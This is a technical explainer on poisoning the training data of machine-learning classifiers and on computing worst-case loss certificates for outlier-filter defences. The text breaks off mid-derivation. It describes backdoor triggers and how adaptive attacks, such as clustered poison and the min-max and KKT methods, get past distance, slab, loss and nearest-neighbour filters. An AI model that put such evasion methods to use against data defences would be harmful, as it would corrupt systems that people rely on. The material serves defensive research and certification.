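# Worst-case loss bounds for defences against training-data poisoning of classifiers

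## What is training-data poisoning, and what would it mean to bound the damage?

Training-data poisoning is an attack in which someone adds, deletes or alters some of the examples that a machine-learning system learns from, so that the trained model behaves badly once people rely on it. The classic targets are classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, such as email into spam and legitimate mail, or film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. A training algorithm adjusts a classifier's numerical parameters until its answers fit a collection of labelled examples, so anyone who can change that collection can influence the parameters.

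Attackers can often get access to training data easily. Spam filters learn from mail that strangers send, and other systems learn from product reviews or insurance claims. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang pointed out in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) that an attacker may need only a new user account. In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the current edition of the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues date the first known poisoning attack to 2006. It targeted a program that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. In 2008 researchers poisoned a spam filter with spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate mail, and the filter then rejected more legitimate mail.

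Many cryptographic algorithms come with a proof of security under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues note that the learning algorithms in common use have no comparable proof, and developers adopt most defences because they appear to work. One line of research instead seeks an upper limit, computed or proved, on the damage that any attacker within a stated budget can do, even with a method nobody has thought of yet. Such a limit is meaningful only if we specify what the attacker may change and how we measure the damage.

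### The game between attacker and defender

Steinhardt and colleagues describe poisoning as a game with two players.

1. The game starts with a clean training set $\mathcal{D}_c$ of $n$ labelled examples, each an independent draw from a distribution $p^*$ over inputs and labels.
2. The attacker studies $\mathcal{D}_c$ and the defence, then adds a poisoned set $\mathcal{D}_p$ of $\epsilon n$ points. The number $\epsilon$ is the budget.
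3. The defender receives the two sets mixed together, trains on the mixture and obtains a model with parameters $\hat\theta$.

The score is the test loss $\mathbf{L}(\hat\theta)$, the model's average loss on fresh, unpoisoned examples from $p^*$. The defender wants it low and the attacker wants it high. The worst-case loss of a defence is the score under the best possible attack:

$$\max_{\mathcal{D}_p:\ |\mathcal{D}_p|=\epsilon n}\ \mathbf{L}(\hat\theta), \qquad \hat\theta=\mathrm{Train}(\mathcal{D}_c\cup\mathcal{D}_p).$$

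"Train" stands for the defender's whole procedure, including any cleaning of the data. The defender chooses this procedure before the attacker acts and cannot change it afterwards.

The formula is hard to compute because the attacker's choice affects the score only through training. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes poisoning in general as a two-level optimisation problem, in which each step of an outer search over poisoned sets contains a complete training problem. Even for linear classifiers with an outlier-removing defence, *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) treats the exact problem as intractable and approximates it. Researchers therefore work with lower and upper bounds on the worst case. Any attack actually carried out gives a lower bound, since the worst attack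 does at least that much damage. An upper bound needs an argument that covers every possible $\mathcal{D}_p$ at once. A certificate is an upper bound guaranteed to hold, under stated assumptions, for every attack within the budget.

In this game the attacker may add points but may not touch existing ones. The reason is practical: deployed systems collect new data all the time, while changing stored data would require a break-in first. Other work allows more. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, use a form that fits almost any threat:

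$$\max_{\tilde{\mathcal{D}}\in\mathcal{T}(\mathcal{D})} J\big(M(\tilde{\mathcal{D}})\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{T}(\mathcal{D})$ is the set of all datasets the attacker can make from the original $\mathcal{D}$, $M$ is the training procedure, and $J$ is the quantity the attacker wants to maximise, such as the number of wrong answers on a test set. Every published bound assumes a particular choice of $\mathcal{T}$, $M$ and $J$, and may be worthless for a different choice.

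### Why the attacker knows everything

The attacker in the game sees the clean training data and knows the defender's algorithm. Koh and colleagues also give the attacker the test set. Sosnin and colleagues add the model's starting parameters and the order in which training reads the examples. Few real attackers have all this information.

Steinhardt and colleagues give two reasons for assuming that the attacker knows so much. Security engineers have held since Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 work on military ciphers that a system should not depend on the secrecy of its design, and a determined attacker can often reverse-engineer the details anyway. Koh and colleagues describe a case where the attacker would naturally know even the test set, which sounds like the least realistic assumption. Someone who wants a fake-news detector to pass every page from one web domain has chosen the test inputs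 and so knows them, but the defender does not know them.

There is also a logical reason to assume an all-knowing attacker, and it matters more for bounds than for attacks. The maximum is taken over all poisoned sets within the budget, so it already includes any set that a less informed attacker could submit. A valid bound against the all-knowing attacker is therefore valid against every other attacker with the same budget and the same powers to change data. The bound may be loose, however, since a real attacker who guesses at the training data may do far less harm than it allows.

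### Kinds of attack

The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks along seven dimensions, including stealth and whether the attack adapts over time. Another survey, *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026), uses four: the attacker's goal, whether the labels are wrong, the attacker's knowledge, and the training set-up (for instance, one central dataset or many participants who each send in updates). The attacker's goal and powers matter most for interpreting a bound.

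**Goal.** An indiscriminate attack aims to raise the error over the whole test distribution. NIST classes it as an availability violation, because a classifier that is wrong often enough is unusable. A targeted attack aims to change the prediction on one or a few chosen test inputs. A subpopulation attack falls between the two and targets every input that shares certain features. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the amount of poison it needs grows in proportion to the size of that group. A backdoor attack teaches the model to respond to a trigger. In the first example, from 2017, the attackers pasted a small patch onto some training images and relabelled them as a class of their choice. The trained model then assigned any image with the patch to that class. Backdoors are the only poisoning attacks in NIST's scheme that require the attacker to control test inputs as well as training data,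 because someone has to add the trigger to the test input.

These goals differ in how visible the damage is. A large indiscriminate attack shows up in ordinary accuracy figures, but the other kinds do not. *SAGE* (2026), a method for cleaning poisoned training sets, explains in its threat model that a targeted attack affects a single input, and a backdoor has no effect on clean test data because the trigger is absent. For the same reason, a bound on average error gives limited protection against these attacks. If a certificate guarantees at most 5% error, an attacker can still cause one chosen input to be misclassified, as long as it falls within that 5%.

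A poisoning attacker may be able to insert examples, delete them, replace them, flip their labels, or make small changes to inputs whose labels stay correct. The last kind, called a clean-label attack, matches some real pipelines. In malware detection, for example, attackers can submit files to a shared threat-intelligence platform, and antivirus engines then assign the labels. Sosnin and colleagues distinguish bounded changes, where each altered example must stay within a fixed distance of the original, from arbitrary substitution, where the attacker can swap in any point from the permitted range of inputs. Substitution includes label flips and small changes as special cases. A certificate against substitution of 50 examples therefore covers 50 label flips, but a certificate against label flips gives no protection against an attacker who can upload new images.

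**Knowledge.** White-box attackers know everything about the system, black-box attackers can at most query it and see its answers, and gray-box attackers have partial knowledge, such as the type of model but not the training data. Attackers with little access often craft their poison against a substitute model and hope it also works on the real one. The attacker's knowledge matters a great deal when designing attacks but hardly at all when proving bounds, for the reason given above. Both Zhao and colleagues and Vassilev and colleagues describe white-box analysis as the way to study the worst case.

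### Counting the budget

Papers that state "3% poison" may mean different amounts of it. Steinhardt and colleagues count poison as a fraction $\epsilon$ of the clean data, as do Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, who let the attacker use any number of points up to that limit. *NT-ML* (2025), a paper on defence against backdoors, instead defines the poisoning rate as a fraction $\gamma$ of all the data, clean and poisoned together. For an attacker who only adds points, the two convert by

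$$\gamma=\frac{\epsilon}{1+\epsilon},\qquad \epsilon=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

Sosnin and colleagues use an absolute count of altered examples. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, use the size of the symmetric difference between the clean and the poisoned training set, that is, the number of examples that appear in one set but not in the other. An insertion or a deletion then costs one unit. A replacement costs two, because the old example disappears and a new one arrives, and a label flip costs two for the same reason. (In a separate analysis of attackers who can only flip labels, the same paper counts each flip once.)

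Take a training set of 13,007 images, the size of one of the datasets described below, and an attacker who handles 390 examples.

| Unit of the budget | Attacker adds 390 | Attacker replaces 390 |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of the clean data | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Fraction of all training data | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| Count of poisoned examples | 390 | 390 |
| Symmetric difference | 390 | 780 |

At this scale the two fractions are nearly equal, but they differ more as the budget grows. At $\epsilon = 0.3$, the attacker adds 3,902 images, which make up 23% of the mixture. An attacker who doubles the dataset has $\epsilon = 1$ but $\gamma = 0.5$. The factor of two in the last row stays the same at every scale. For example, a guarantee that holds up to a symmetric difference of 390 covers 390 insertions but only 195 replacements.

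### Loss and error

Much of the theory concerns linear classifiers with two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. Such a classifier multiplies each feature of the input $x$ by a parameter and adds the results to get a score $\langle\theta,x\rangle$. The sign of the score is the prediction. The product $y\langle\theta,x\rangle$ is positive when the prediction is right, and larger when it is right by a wider margin.

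The quantity people care about in the end is the 0/1 error, the share of test examples that the classifier gets wrong:

$$\mathrm{err}(\theta)=\frac{\#\{\,i\le m:\ y_i\langle\theta,x_i\rangle\le 0\,\}}{m}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of test examples, and the numerator counts those whose product $y_i\langle\theta,x_i\rangle$ is not positive. The 0/1 error makes a poor target for training, because it stays flat under small changes of the parameters and then jumps. A support vector machine (SVM), a standard linear classifier, minimises the hinge loss instead:

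$$\ell(\theta;x,y)=\max\big(0,\;1-y\langle\theta,x\rangle\big).$$

An example that the model classifies correctly with a margin of 2.5 has hinge loss 0. If the margin is 0.4, the classification is still correct but the loss is 0.6, and if the margin is −1, the classification is wrong and the loss is 2. The function is convex in $\theta$, so an optimiser cannot get stuck at a local minimum that is worse than the global one. The defender usually adds a regularisation term, which penalises large parameters.

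The training loss is the average of $\ell$ over the examples used in training, and the test loss is the average of $\ell$ over fresh examples from $p^*$. Without an attacker, the two tend to be close when the training set is large and the model is suitably regularised. Poisoning can widen the gap between them because the attacker's points are in the training set but not in the test distribution.

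The average hinge loss is never below the 0/1 error rate, because every misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1. Any upper bound on the average hinge loss is therefore also an upper bound on the error rate. In one attack on an image classifier with $\epsilon=0.3$, Steinhardt and colleagues raised the test hinge loss from 0.03 to 0.69 and the error from 1% to 40%. But a high hinge loss does not always mean a high error rate. An average hinge loss of 0.5 could come from 5% of the test examples with a loss of 10 each, and then the error would be only 5%.

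### Sound and complete certificates

Suppose the true worst-case error of a defence at a 3% budget is 8%, and three methods of analysis give upper bounds of 20%, 8% and 5%. The first bound is correct but unhelpful, the second is exact, and the third is false. A sound method never certifies anything untrue, so the first two methods are sound in this example and the third is not. A complete method can always confirm a property that holds. The first method is not complete, because it cannot confirm that the error stays below 10%, although this is true. Sosnin and colleagues borrow this definition of completeness from the verification of already trained networks.

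A certificate must be sound, because an unsound one is only an estimate that may understate the damage. Completeness has to be weighed against computation. Methods that over-approximate what the attacker can achieve scale to larger models, but their bounds may be vacuous, such as an error of at most 100%. Exact methods avoid this slack but need so much computation that Sosnin and colleagues demonstrate theirs only on small models. Soundness also depends on assumptions. The guarantees of Sosnin and colleagues apply to one fixed random seed for training, and the bounds of Steinhardt and colleagues are approximate and depend on conditions about the clean data.

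Certificates also differ in what they guarantee. Steinhardt and colleagues bound an average over the test distribution, whereas Levine and Feizi give a pointwise certificate, which guarantees that the prediction for one test input stays the same under any attack within the budget. Both groups use the phrase "certified defense", and Levine and Feizi distinguish the two meanings. A pointwise certificate does not by itself mean that the prediction is correct.

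### Outlier filters and the feasible set

If a defender trains on all the data they receive, a single poisoned point can in some cases change the model arbitrarily. The obvious remedy is an outlier filter, also called data sanitisation, which deletes suspicious training points before the model is trained on the rest. This defence assumes that poisoned points that look just like clean data should have little effect on the model, so harmful points should look unusual.

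Koh and colleagues break the defence into four steps. The defender first computes some summary $\beta$ of the data, such as the average position of each class. A score function $s_\beta(x,y)$ then measures how odd each point is, for instance by its distance from the average of its class, and a threshold $\tau_y$ for each class fixes which points may stay:

$$\mathcal{F}_\beta=\{(x,y): s_\beta(x,y)<\tau_y\}.$$

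In the third step the defender discards everything outside $\mathcal{F}_\beta$, and in the fourth it trains on what remains. A typical threshold removes the most unusual 5% of each class, so the filter always discards some honest data along with any poison it catches.

The set $\mathcal{F}_\beta$ is the feasible set. It also excludes invalid inputs, such as an image with a pixel brightness outside the range 0 to 1 or an email that contains a word two and a half times. An attacker gains nothing by adding points outside the feasible set, because the filter removes them. To bound the damage from any attack, we can therefore limit the search to points inside it. A smaller feasible set leaves less room for harm, provided that the filter has not also removed examples that the classifier needs.

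If the defender fixes the feasible set in advance, say by allowing only words from an approved list, poison cannot change it. But nearly every practical filter computes $\beta$ from the incoming data, so the poisoned points influence what counts as an outlier. This difference affects all the mathematics that follows.

### Four datasets

Steinhardt and colleagues tested their bounds on four two-class datasets, which Koh and colleagues reused. MNIST-1-7 contains handwritten 1s and 7s. Dogfish contains photographs of dogs and fish, each represented by 2,048 numbers that an existing neural network computes from the image. Enron contains emails, about 30% of them spam, and IMDB contains film reviews labelled positive or negative. Both text datasets represent a document by the words it contains, ignoring their order, with one dimension for each distinct word. The errors below are those Koh and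 colleagues report for an SVM trained without poison. The last column gives the number of points an attacker may add at $\epsilon=0.03$.

| Dataset | Training examples | Test examples | Dimension | Allowed feature values | Clean error | Poison at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 13,007 | 2,163 | 784 | 0 to 1 | 0.7% | 390 |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 600 | 2,048 | any real number | 1.3% | 54 |
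| Enron | 4,137 | 1,035 | 5,116 | whole numbers from 0 | 2.9% | 124 |
| IMDB | 25,000 | 25,000 | 89,527 | whole numbers from 0 | 11.9% | 750 |

(The 2017 paper lists 5,166 dimensions for Enron, but the difference is too small to matter.) MNIST-1-7 has many more examples than dimensions, while IMDB has far fewer. The clean errors differ almost as widely, so any bound has to be compared with the clean error on the same dataset. A certified error of 12% would mean almost no damage on IMDB but a seventeenfold increase in error on MNIST-1-7.

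## Why is testing a defence against known attacks not enough?

The obvious way to judge a filter on these four datasets is to attack it and measure the damage. Suppose a tester tries $k$ attacks, all within the budget, and $L_i$ is the test loss after attack number $i$. Each $L_i$ is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss $W$, so for any valid upper bound $U$

$$\max_{i\le k} L_i\ \le\ W\ \le\ U.$$

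The defender needs an upper bound on the worst-case loss $W$, but testing attacks gives only a lower bound, which further attacks can only raise. Even if every tested attack fails, $W$ may still be large.

In ordinary machine learning tests, a classifier's accuracy on a random sample predicts its accuracy on further examples from the same distribution. But known attacks are not a random sample of future attacks, because a future attacker chooses a method after studying the defence. Even if a defence stops twenty known attacks, we therefore learn very little about its chance of stopping the next one.

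Koh and colleagues took five common outlier filters that had held up against earlier attacks and designed new attacks to get past them. Their experiments show most clearly how large the gap can be in practice.

### The five filters

All five filters follow the four-step scheme described above and differ in how they score a point.

The L2 filter measures the distance from a point to the centre of its class:

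$$\beta_y=\text{mean of all } x \text{ with label } y,\qquad s_\beta(x,y)=\|x-\beta_y\|_2.$$

The slab filter uses the same two class centres but measures distance only along the line that joins them:

$$s_\beta(x,y)=\big|(\beta_{+1}-\beta_{-1})^\top(x-\beta_y)\big|.$$

For example, suppose the centre of class $+1$ is at $(2,0)$ and the centre of the other class is at $(-2,0)$, and consider two points labelled $+1$. The point $(2,5)$ has an L2 score of 5 but a slab score of 0, because it is displaced from its centre perpendicular to the line joining the two centres. The point $(-1,0)$ has a lower L2 score, 3, but a slab score of 12, because it is on the wrong side of the boundary between the classes. The slab filter is designed to catch points like $(-1,0)$.

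The loss filter trains a model on all the data, including the poison, and deletes the points the model fits worst. The SVD filter uses singular-value decomposition to find the few directions along which the dataset varies most, and scores each point by how much of it lies outside those directions. The nearest-neighbour filter scores each point by its distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour.

### What 3% poison did

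The attacker in these experiments could add poison equal to 3% of the clean data. The defender removed the highest-scoring 5% of each class and trained a linear SVM on the rest. On Enron, the attacker added 124 emails and the defender deleted about 213 in total.

Koh and colleagues tested each attack against five filters separately and scored it by the lowest error it caused against any of them. An attack therefore had to get past all five filters to count as a success.

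They built three attacks. The influence attack adjusts the poison step by step in whichever direction raises the test loss. The KKT attack, named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions for an optimum, first picks a bad model and then looks for poison that would make the defender learn it. The min-max attack extends Steinhardt and colleagues' method for computing upper bounds, which the next section explains. The table also includes simpler influence and min-max attacks from earlier work.

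| Attack | Enron error | IMDB error |
|---|---|---|
| No poison | 2.9% | 11.9% |
| Earlier gradient attack | about 10% at most | – |
| Earlier min-max attack | 10.0% | – |
| Influence | 18.3% | too slow to run |
| KKT | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 29.2% |

With the min-max attack, adding 124 emails to the training data made the classifier mislabel about 215 more of the 1,035 test emails. On IMDB, adding 750 reviews caused over 4,300 more errors on the 25,000 test reviews.

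Each row of the table is a lower bound on the same unknown quantity. A tester who had only the two earlier attacks would have put the damage on Enron at around 10%, less than half of the 23.7% or more that the filters allow. Even 10% is more than three times the clean error, so the filters did not fully stop the earlier attacks. The 23.7% is also only a lower bound. Koh and colleagues made approximations that favour the defender, such as ignoring poison designed to make the filter discard especially useful clean examples.

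Test results also depend on computing power. To reach 17% error on Enron, the influence attack needed 286 minutes and the KKT attack 27 seconds. A tester with only an hour and the influence attack would have reported a lower error on Enron and had no result for IMDB. Both outcomes would have been due to limited computing time, not the strength of the filter.

The image datasets were much less vulnerable. The influence attack raised the error on Dogfish from 1% to 8% and had no appreciable effect on MNIST-1-7. Koh and colleagues suspect that the text datasets are easier to attack because they have high dimension and poorly separated classes.

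### Why the filters failed

Outlier filters work well against accidental errors, such as a faulty sensor reading or a typo, because each error produces a lone point far from the rest of the data. But a single attacker places all the poisoned points and can coordinate them.

If the attacker puts many poisoned points close together, each has plenty of near neighbours, so none looks isolated to the nearest-neighbour filter. A large enough cluster also weakens the SVD filter, because it becomes one of the main directions in the data, which the filter treats as normal. The two filters contributed almost nothing in tests by Koh and colleagues, whose attacks did no more damage when they dropped these filters from consideration.

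Koh and colleagues proved that, for common linear models, an attacker can cluster the poison this way without making it less harmful.

**Two-point theorem.** Suppose that a defender discards everything outside a fixed feasible set and then trains a two-class SVM or logistic regression (another standard linear classifier) by minimising the regularised training loss. Suppose also that, for each label, the feasible inputs form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two feasible inputs contains only feasible inputs. If some set of $\tilde n$ feasible poisoned points makes the defender learn parameters $\hat\theta$, then there is a set of at most $\tilde n$ poisoned points that leads to the same $\hat\theta$ and occupies only two distinct locations, one per class. (The number of copies at each location may be a fraction.)

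The proof is short for the SVM. The regularised training loss is strictly convex, so the defender learns $\hat\theta$ exactly when the gradients at $\hat\theta$ sum to zero:

$$\lambda\hat\theta+\sum_{\text{clean}}\nabla\ell(\hat\theta;x,y)+\sum_{\text{poison}}\nabla\ell(\hat\theta;x,y)=0.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the regularisation strength. The equation depends on the poison only through its sum, so any poison with the same sum has the same effect. With the hinge loss, a point whose margin $y\langle\hat\theta,x\rangle$ exceeds 1 contributes nothing, and a point with a margin below 1 contributes $-yx$.

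Let $m$ be the number of poisoned points with label $+1$ and a margin below 1. Together they contribute $-(x_1+\dots+x_m)$, the same as $m$ copies of their average $\bar x$. The average is feasible because the feasible set is convex. Its margin is the average of the original margins, so it is also below 1. The attacker can therefore replace the $m$ points with $m$ copies of $\bar x$ without changing the learned model. The same argument applies to the label $-1$. Fractions arise because a point with a margin of exactly 1 may contribute anything from 0 to $-yx$.

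The L2, slab, loss and SVD filters all have convex feasible sets, and clustered poison passes the nearest-neighbour filter anyway. For an SVM with $k$ classes, the corresponding number of locations is $k(k-1)$. The theorem assumes a fixed feasible set, whereas a real filter recomputes its summary $\beta$ whenever the poison changes. Koh and colleagues argue that the recomputed set will usually shift in favour of clustered poison, but this argument is heuristic and not part of the proof. Deleting exact duplicates would not help much, since slightly different copies have nearly the same effect.

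The L2 and slab filters are harder to evade by clustering poisoned points. They depend on class centres, and 3% of the data cannot move an average far once the filter has excluded distant points. Against these two filters, the attacks stayed inside the feasible set. The L2 filter was still essential because it limits how far away the poison can lie, but on Enron and IMDB the feasible set was large enough for the attacks to do a lot of harm.

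The loss filter rests on a different assumption, that poison must fit the model badly. This would be true if the defender could compare each point with a model trained on clean data, but the defender only has a model trained on the poisoned mixture. Poison that has succeeded in moving this model tends to fit it well. Poison with a high loss has often failed, because fitting the clean data and leaving the poisoned points misclassified lowered the total loss more. The earlier min-max attack used points of this kind, and the loss filter held it to 10.0%. The newer version used points that a bad model would fit well, so the filter was unlikely to remove them.

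The loss filter reduced the damage by a few percentage points on Enron, and it did better when the attacker guessed the defender's training method wrongly. When the defender made a single pass over the data instead of training to the exact optimum, or used the logistic loss instead of the hinge loss, the loss filter cut the damage substantially, though the attacks remained effective against the other four filters. This is some comfort in practice but not much use for a worst-case guarantee, which has to cover an attacker who guesses correctly.

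### Stronger regularisation can make things worse

Regularisation limits how far any single example can pull the model, so it seems like a useful extra defence. Koh and colleagues tested this on Enron. They designed poison for a defender who uses $\lambda=0.09$, then trained with $\lambda$ from 0.009 to 0.9.

With the L2 filter as the defence, test error generally rose as regularisation became stronger. The poison was the same each time and the L2 filter does not depend on the trained model, so the increase must have come from the training. Koh and colleagues suggest that a heavily regularised model cannot fit both the clean data and the poison, so its fit to the clean data gets worse. If the attacks had worked by exploiting overfitting, the error should have fallen. The effect of regularisation is harder to isolate with the loss filter, which sometimes removed more of the poison when regularisation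 was stronger.

Weak regularisation did not solve the problem either. At $\lambda=0.009$ the influence attack caused less than 10% error against the L2 filter, but the min-max attack still caused 22%. Someone who tested only the influence attack might have concluded that lowering $\lambda$ had worked.

Other researchers are more optimistic about regularisation. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021), in *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters*, argue that tests with a fixed $\lambda$ give an "overly pessimistic view" of robustness, because a real defender would choose $\lambda$ after receiving the data. *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023) reports that regularisation significantly reduces the damage to logistic regression and neural networks when the defender tunes its strength on a small set of trusted examples.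 These results are compatible with those of Koh and colleagues, whose defender had no trusted examples and did not adjust $\lambda$ to the poison. But all of these results come from particular attacks, so they do not establish what regularisation does in the worst case.

### How researchers test defences

Koh and colleagues concluded chiefly that defenders should test against adaptive attacks, which are built specifically to beat their defence. Researchers who study test-time attacks, which alter the input to a finished model and not its training data, had already learned this after seeing defences broken. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), a study of layered defences for language models that look up documents, describes three examples. One team broke ten proposed detectors by optimising against the statistic that each detector used. A second examined nine defences from a single conference and found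 that seven owed their apparent strength to an effect that adaptive attacks could get around. A third then broke thirteen more defences.

Research on poisoning does not always consider attackers who adapt to the defence. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences published between 2018 and 2025. About 58% of the defences had been considered against an adaptive attacker, with 67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences. Most papers tested between one and five attacks, and the five most popular attacks all dated from 2021 or earlier. Only 9 papers measured how stealthy the attacks were.

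Abad and colleagues also ran nearly 2,800 experiments of their own with published defences, and the results depended heavily on the setting. Several defences worked well on MNIST, the ten-digit collection from which MNIST-1-7 comes. On ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, only one defence both blocked the attacks and left the classifier usable. Newer defences did not always stop older attacks. In one setting, the original patch attack of 2017 still had a success rate of 93.8% against a defence. Surviving a sophisticated attack therefore does not guarantee that a defence will survive a crude one.

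New attacks keep exploiting gaps of this kind. *TraceGuard* (2026), which proposes its own filter, notes that adaptive attackers have repeatedly suppressed the feature a defence relied on while keeping their attacks effective. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026), none of the six existing defences tested, which included distance, slab and loss filters and a voting ensemble, consistently stopped a new targeted attack on malware detectors. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) reports similar weaknesses in defences for models that predict a number instead of a class.

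Adaptive testing is clearly better than testing with old attacks, but the inequality at the start of this section applies to it too. All three new attacks in the table above were designed with the filters in mind, and their results on Enron still range from 18.3% to 23.7%.

### Test settings change the result

An attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) reran several attacks on neural networks that classify images, changing one experimental condition at a time. They first reproduced the original conditions as closely as they could. Under these conditions, the feature collision attack, which makes poisoned images resemble the target in the network's internal representation, succeeded 92% of the time, and the related convex polytope attack succeeded 88% of the time.

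Adding data augmentation, the routine practice of randomly flipping and cropping the training images, then reduced the success rates to 51% and 19%. For another attack, a backdoor with a hidden trigger, switching to a more common network architecture cut the success rate from 69% to 18%. All three attacks succeeded less than 20% of the time when the attackers had to craft their poison on a different architecture from the victim's. Simply flipping the target image from left to right reduced feature collision's success rate to 7%.

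Schwarzschild and colleagues reasonably concluded that many published attacks are less dangerous than their headline figures suggest. The same numbers imply that tests can also make a defence look better than it is. If the defence comes with augmentation or a new architecture, the attack may fail because of that change rather than the defence itself.

In a benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues, an attack called Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 2.3% of trials against networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 500 poisoned images. On another image collection, TinyImageNet, the same attack succeeded in 44% of trials with 250 poisoned images. The size of the training set alone did not explain such differences. When the researchers varied it and kept the poison at 1%, they found no consistent trend across attacks. A result at 1% poison on one dataset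 is therefore a poor guide to the result at 1% on another.

Average success rates can also mislead, because some attacks work much more reliably than others. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to make a network assign each of 100 aeroplane photographs from CIFAR-10 to each of the nine other classes. They altered 1% of the training images and repeated every attack on eight newly trained networks. The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the attacks worked every time and 17.44% worked less than 40% of the time.

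Photographs that a clean network classified inconsistently during training were generally the easier targets. Xu and colleagues argue that anyone measuring an attack should concentrate on the hardest targets, since nearly any attack succeeds on the easy ones. A defender should concentrate on the easiest ones, because a real attacker may be free to pick the easiest target, where the success rate is 100% rather than 79%.

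### What attack tests are still good for

Attacks are still useful to someone who wants a guarantee. An upper bound may be far higher than the error an attacker can actually cause, and a strong attack is the most direct way to find out. If an analysis certifies an error of at most 30% and an attack causes 28%, the bound is nearly tight. If the best known attack causes only 5%, either the bound is loose or the attack is weak, and more work is needed to tell which.

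Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, combine attacks and proofs in this way. For a chosen test input, they ask how many training labels an attacker must flip before some linear classifier fits all the changed labels and gives the answer the attacker wants. They prove that finding this number exactly is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. They therefore compute lower and upper bounds on it. The size of any successful set of flips is an upper bound. In one dataset of handwritten digits, flipping two labels among thousands was enough to make a classifier label a 0 as a 4.

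For the other side of the bracket, they split the training data into small parts, compute the exact minimum for each part and add up the results. Flips that work for the whole dataset must also work within each part, so the true number cannot be lower than this sum. (The directions are reversed here because the quantity is the attacker's cost. An attack gives an upper bound on the cost, and a proof gives a lower one.)

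The experiments of Koh and colleagues also help to interpret the earlier certificates of Steinhardt and colleagues. Those certificates showed that the L2 and slab filters together protect MNIST-1-7 and Dogfish against small amounts of poison, but they gave no useful guarantee for Enron and IMDB. From the certificates alone, nobody could tell whether the filters were weak on text or the calculation was too pessimistic. The attacks largely resolved this by showing that, at 3% poison on Enron, no valid analysis of any of the five filters can certify an error below 23.7%. On MNIST-1-7, the influence attack achieved almost nothing, and the certificate gives reason to attribute this to the filters rather than to a poor choice of attack.

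## How can one compute a loss bound for a defence that removes outliers?

Steinhardt and colleagues calculated the certificates for MNIST-1-7 and Dogfish by replacing the attacker's two-level problem, which is intractable in general, with a convex minimisation that standard software can solve. The resulting bounds, however, may be well above the true worst-case loss.

The simplest version of the calculation applies to a filter with a fixed feasible set $\mathcal{F}$, such as a list of approved words. A filter that measures distances from the true centre of each class is also fixed, although no real defender knows the true centres. Steinhardt and colleagues study this idealised filter because bad news about it is informative: if an attacker can get past a filter with perfect knowledge of the centres, there is reason to worry about filters that must estimate them. (Filters fitted to poisoned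 data need a separate analysis.)

### From test loss to minimax loss

Let $L(\theta;S)$ be the sum of the losses of model $\theta$ over a set of examples $S$. Among models with $\|\theta\|_2\le\rho$, a constraint that acts as regularisation, the defender picks the model $\hat\theta$ with the lowest total loss on the points that pass the filter. We want an upper bound on the test loss $\mathbf{L}(\hat\theta)$ that holds for every poisoned set.

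| Step | Relation | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the test loss with the average loss on the clean training data | ≈ | approximation |
| Add the loss on the poisoned points | ≤ | always true |
| Assume that the filter keeps all the clean data | ≈ | approximation |
| Let the attacker move after the defender | ≤ | always true |

**Test loss to clean training loss.** Without an attacker, these two losses are usually close. But the attacker sees the clean data and can steer the defender towards a model for which the two differ, so it is not enough for them to agree for one model fixed in advance. They must agree for all allowed models at once. A standard result in learning theory guarantees this for the hinge loss. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the two losses differ for every allowed model by at most

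$$\frac{\rho R}{\sqrt n}\left(2+\sqrt{\tfrac12\ln\tfrac1\delta}\right),$$

where $R$ is the greatest length of any input. For the 13,007 training images of MNIST-1-7 and $\delta=0.01$, this comes to about $0.031\,\rho R$. The product $\rho R$ limits the size of the score that any allowed model can give any input. If scores can reach 3, the guaranteed difference is 0.09, which is not negligible next to the bounds reported below. The guarantee is a worst case, however, and the actual difference may be much smaller.

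**Adding the loss on the poison.** No example has a negative loss, so adding the poisoned points to the sum can only increase it:

$$\frac1n L(\hat\theta;\mathcal{D}_c)\ \le\ \frac1n L\big(\hat\theta;\mathcal{D}_c\cup(\mathcal{D}_p\cap\mathcal{F})\big).$$

Originally, the attacker wanted to maximise the loss on clean data while the defender minimised the loss on the mixture. After this step, the attacker maximises the same mixture loss that the defender minimises, which makes the problem solvable. The added terms measure how well the model fits the poison, which doesn't matter in itself. If the trained model fits the poison well, these terms are close to zero and the inequality is nearly tight.

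In practice, the filter removes some clean examples, but the analysis assumes that the defender trains on all of the clean data $\mathcal{D}_c$ together with the poison that passes the filter. The resulting model $\tilde\theta$ should be close to $\hat\theta$ unless the filter removes clean examples that are important for training the classifier.

By definition, $\tilde\theta$ minimises the total loss on the mixture, so the quantity to bound is now

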